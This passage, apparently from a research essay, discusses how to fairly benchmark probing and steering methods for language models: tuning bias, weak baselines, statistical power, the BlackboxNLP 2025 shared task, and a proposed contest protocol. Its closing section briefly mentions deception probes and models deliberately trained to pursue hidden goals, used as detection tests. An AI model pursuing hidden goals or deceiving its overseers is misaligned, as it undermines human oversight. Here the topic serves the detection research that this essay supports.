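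The data used to choose settings can also change which method wins. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's dataset of coloured digits, the relationship between colour and digit changes in the test data. When they chose settings using data like the training data, ERM reached 52.0% accuracy and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method intended for such changes, reached 51.8%. When they used data like the test data instead, ERM reached 58.5% and IRM 70.2%. The second comparison is relevant only to someone who already has labelled examples like the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore recommend that anyone who proposes a method should specify how to choose its settings. They also repeated their entire study three times, including the search for settings, in case one method had won by luck.

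Automation makes selection a bigger problem, because a program can try far more variants than a person. *FML-bench* (2026) had AI agents try to improve on ERM with the same coloured digits. The Gemini team's automated search produced about 2,500 probe designs. After a search that large, the best score on the data used for the search is weak evidence of an improvement.

### Tasks and measures that are too easy

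On AxBench's detection task, the best probe's AUROC was only 0.028 higher than that of word counts, which made it hard to tell good methods apart.

A measure can also be too easy to score well on. One common measure in metric learning depends only on the first image that a search returns. Musgrave and colleagues point out that a list of ten images with only the first correct and a list with all ten correct both score 100%. The two lists score 10% and 100% on their preferred measure, which also depends on the rest of the list. On another popular measure, a network with random weights scored 81 out of 100 because the dataset had about 20,000 categories.

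Researchers can find such problems by including methods that should do badly, such as SteerScope's shuffled labels for steering or word counts for probes. In one of Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues' tests, recommending the most popular items to everyone beat all the personalised methods, including the neural network. The network's inventors had not tried this, so they could not have noticed how heavily their dataset rewarded popularity.

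If a text-only classifier performs nearly as well as the best probe, the task needs harder examples. For a deception probe, these might include honest texts about lying and lies that contain no suspicious words.

### Baselines whose scores vary

Much of the apparent progress in metric learning seems to have come from a weak 2016 implementation of older methods, which used only a small fraction of the available image pairs and a badly chosen setting. Many later researchers copied its low scores instead of rerunning the old methods. They also used different networks. Before any training on the task, one popular network found a correct first match for 41% of bird images and another for 51%, so switching networks could look like a ten-point improvement in the method.

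Researchers still report very different scores for ERM, even on the same benchmark. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ERM's accuracy was 85.7% in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study, 86.2% in *Domain Generalization Guided by Large-Scale Pre-Trained Priors* (2024), 79.8% in *Invariance Principle Meets Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2024) and 83.8% in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). The 79.8% figure comes from a different rule for choosing settings, but the same rule lowered Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's figure only to 83.3%. The choice of baseline score can decide whether a new method looks useful. SAGM, a newer method, had similar scores in two of these comparisons, 86.7% and 86.4%, but it led ERM by 0.5 points in the first and 2.6 in the second.

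In steering, too, a baseline's score depends on the concepts, the layer, the range of strengths and the judge. Difference-of-means scored 0.322 on Gemma-2-9B in AxBench, at the better of two layers, and 0.48 when Xenos and colleagues ran it on 50 of AxBench's concepts. Bao and colleagues took their Gemma scores for prompting, difference-of-means and LoReFT from earlier papers, which saves computation and is reasonable if nothing else has changed.

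The safest approach is to rerun the baseline alongside the new method and explain any large difference from the baseline's published score. Researchers could also publish the steered models' answers so that others can score old and new methods with the same judge.

### Results at a single setting

Suppose method A raises the concept rating by 1.0 and lowers math accuracy by 10 points, while method B raises the rating by 0.8 and lowers accuracy by 3 points. These figures don't show which method is better. If we reduced A's strength until it also lowered accuracy by only 3 points, it might raise the rating by only 0.6, and B would be better for anyone who can't accept a larger loss. At a loss of 10 points, A might still be better.

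Researchers should therefore run each method at several strengths and plot its effect against the damage to the model's other abilities. Bao and colleagues told a model to avoid a concept, then steered it towards that concept with vectors that act on every token, using 100%, 80% and 50% strength. Adjusting the strength did not remove the trade-off between resisting the instruction and preserving other abilities. PrOSV offered a better balance, which a test at one strength would have shown less clearly.

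The same applies to detection, where a probe's results at one false-alarm rate may not hold at another. It also applies to recommendations. In Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues' audit, whether the best neural method beat the linear model depended on the measure. The neural method found more of the items users liked in lists of 100 (54.8% against 52.9%), but the linear model scored slightly higher on how well it ordered the top 20 (0.247 against 0.245).

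### Too few concepts to detect a small gain

Some concepts are much easier to steer towards than others, so the best comparison tests both methods on the same concepts. For each concept, we subtract the baseline's score from the new method's. If these differences have a standard deviation of s, their average over n concepts has a standard error of s/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain at the usual 5% significance level, the gain must be about 2.8 standard errors, so:

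number of concepts = (2.8 × s / gain)²

Suppose each method's overall steering score has a standard deviation of 0.4 across concepts, and the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.6. The variance of the differences is then 2 × 0.4² × (1 − 0.6) = 0.128, so their standard deviation, s, is about 0.36.

| Concepts tested | Smallest gain with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.14 |
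| 100 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.045 |
| 2,000 | 0.022 |

The values for the spread and correlation are assumed, and the figure for ten concepts is slightly optimistic. Under these assumptions, 50 concepts would be enough to confirm a lead of 0.22, like the one CCS had over difference-of-means. It would take about 2,000 to confirm a lead of 0.022, which was FLAS's lead over prompting on new concepts in the larger model. If each method were tested on its own set of concepts, the variance would be 0.32 instead of 0.128, and each set would have to be two and a half times as large.

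More answers per concept would help less, because they would reduce the noise in each concept's score, but the methods' relative performance would still vary from one concept to another. Testing more concepts also can't show whether a result holds for other models.

When each question has one right and one wrong answer, two methods' scores can differ only because of the questions on which they disagree. *Sweep Less, Steer More* tested each behaviour with 50 multiple-choice questions. Suppose two methods disagree on ten of the 50, and one is right on seven of those ten, which gives it a lead of eight percentage points. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur 34% of the time, as it would with ten coin tosses. The paper partly avoided this problem by basing its conclusions on medians over 15 combinations of model and behaviour.

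### A shared task for interpretability methods

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on how language models work, ran a contest in 2025 with some of these safeguards. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The contest did not cover steering or concept detection, but its problems were related.

In one track, entrants looked for circuits, which are small sets of a model's components and connections that produce a particular behaviour, such as working out from a sentence which of two people received an apple. In the other, they looked for the part of an activation that stores a particular fact, such as which country a city is in. The organisers tested this by replacing that part with its value from another input and checking whether the model's answer changed as expected.

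Entrants could develop and tune their methods on public data. They then uploaded their results to a leaderboard, which scored them on private test data. For the task about two people, the private data contained names and objects absent from the public data. The organisers used only model-task pairs where the model was at least 75% accurate, since there is little point in looking for the circuit behind an ability the model lacks.

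Four teams entered ten methods. One team combined existing ways of scoring a circuit's connections, trying the mean, a weighted average, the highest score and the lowest score. The mean worked best, much as in the forecast combination puzzle. The table shows the team's results on a measure of how well the circuits perform the task, where higher is better.

| Task and model | Best existing method | Average of three existing methods | Average of those three and a fourth |
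|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, GPT-2 | 2.30 | 2.11 | 2.43 |
| Two people, Qwen-2.5 | 1.63 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 1.16 | 0.79 | 1.19 |

The average of four methods did best on this measure. Part of its success came from the fourth method, a slower search that started from the results of a fast one and scored 2.37, 1.71 and 1.16 on its own. On multiple choice, the average of three methods did much worse than the best of the three. An average depends on having good methods to combine, as Qian and colleagues found for forecasts.

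No team won overall. Another team discarded connections that helped on some examples and hurt on others, and it did especially well on a measure of how closely a circuit matches the full model's behaviour. The averaging team submitted results for only three of the 11 combinations of model and task, and the organisers did not measure how much computation the methods used.

Only one team entered the track on stored facts. It extended the strongest baseline, distributed alignment search, in two ways. One version used an extra neural network in training, and the simpler version generally did about as well. On Llama 3.1, both versions raised the success rate for a city's country from 58% to 70%, averaged over layers. On an arithmetic task, the simpler version scored 53% and the baseline 54%.

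### A protocol for probes and steering

A contest for probing and steering methods could borrow more from forecasting. The proposal below is an inference from that field, and nobody appears to have tried all of it on language models.

An organiser with no method in the contest should run both the entries and the baselines. Entrants would submit code instead of finished probes or vectors. For each test concept, the code would receive a description, some labelled examples and access to the model, and would return a probe or an intervention. The organiser could then keep the test concepts secret, so entrants couldn't tune their methods to them.

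The hidden concepts should include behaviours that are hard to describe in a prompt, as well as ordinary topics like AxBench's. Some should come from sources other than SAE features, so that the set doesn't favour SAEs. After each round, the organiser should publish the concepts and write new ones. Hand warned that some methods will do well on a popular collection of datasets by chance, and that this problem gets worse as more people use the collection. Using new concepts each round would reduce the problem, much as M6 did by having entrants forecast values that did not yet exist.

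Every entry, including prompting, would get the same number of trials and the same limit on computation. The limit has to be practical. If each trial uses ten answers, 20 trials for each of 500 concepts would require 100,000 answers per method and model. A shortcut such as ranking layers by d′ would reduce that number, but the organiser would need to check that it doesn't handicap particular methods.

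The organiser should run the baseline under the same conditions as the new method and report scores relative to it, as the M4 forecasting competition did with its overall weighted average (OWA). Suppose difference-of-means averages 0.3, prompting 1.0 and a new method 0.6. The new method scores twice as much as difference-of-means but only 60% as much as prompting, and readers need both figures. The organiser should average each method's scores over all the concepts before dividing, because difference-of-means may score 0 on some concepts and dividing by 0 is undefined. The organiser should also measure side effects at several steering strengths and report them in separate columns.

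The organiser should also run each method with different numbers of training examples, perhaps 6, 24, 144 and 1,000, and plot its score at each size. A contest with only one training size could mislead many users, since the ranking can change with the amount of data, as it did for LoRA in SteerScope. Drawing several random training sets at each size would show how much a method's score depends on the particular examples.

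The last baseline would be an equal-weight average of simple methods. For detection, the organiser could put the scores from difference-of-means, logistic regression and word counts on the same scale and average them. Suppose two probes each separate the groups by two standard deviations, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging their scores raises the separation to 2 / √0.75, or 2.31, and the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.95 if the scores are normally distributed. A new probe with an AUROC of 0.94 would beat each existing probe but not their average.

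For steering, the organiser could scale several directions from the same layer to length 1 and average them. Whether this would help is less clear, because steering with the average direction may not produce the average of the separate effects. Braun's vectors from different kinds of prompt may be good candidates, because they differed a lot but worked about equally well.

Finally, the organiser should publish the results for every concept, along with the overall ranking. As Hand pointed out, users care about their own problem more than about average performance, and a method that does badly on most kinds of data may be very good on one. Someone who wants to reduce flattery could then look at the results for similar behaviours.

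### Would a contest reward scores over understanding?

Many interpretability researchers want to understand how models work, and a contest might draw effort away from that towards small gains on a narrow measure. The shared task shows how these goals can conflict. The organisers warn that very flexible methods can find almost any feature, including some that are not in the model, because they can learn to compute the feature themselves. A high score might then reflect the method more than the model. For this reason, the organisers think the nonlinear entries, which scored well, need further checks.

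The organiser of a contest could include some of those checks by running each method on a copy of the model with random weights, or on the original model with shuffled labels. A method that still seems to find the concept has probably not learned much about how the real model represents it.

Understanding why a method works also depends on accurate comparisons. Musgrave and colleagues note that if a method's improvement doesn't exist, any explanation of it must be wrong. For instance, a theory of why SAE probes do better with corrupted labels would have been wasted effort, because the advantage disappeared in the larger study.

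The objection is stronger for research that does not start with a named concept. A contest needs a correct answer to score against, and a search for unexpected concepts has none. Organisers could train a model to pursue a hidden goal and ask entrants to find it, and researchers have already built such models to test deception probes. But a goal deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so success in such a contest would be limited evidence that a method can find accidental goals.
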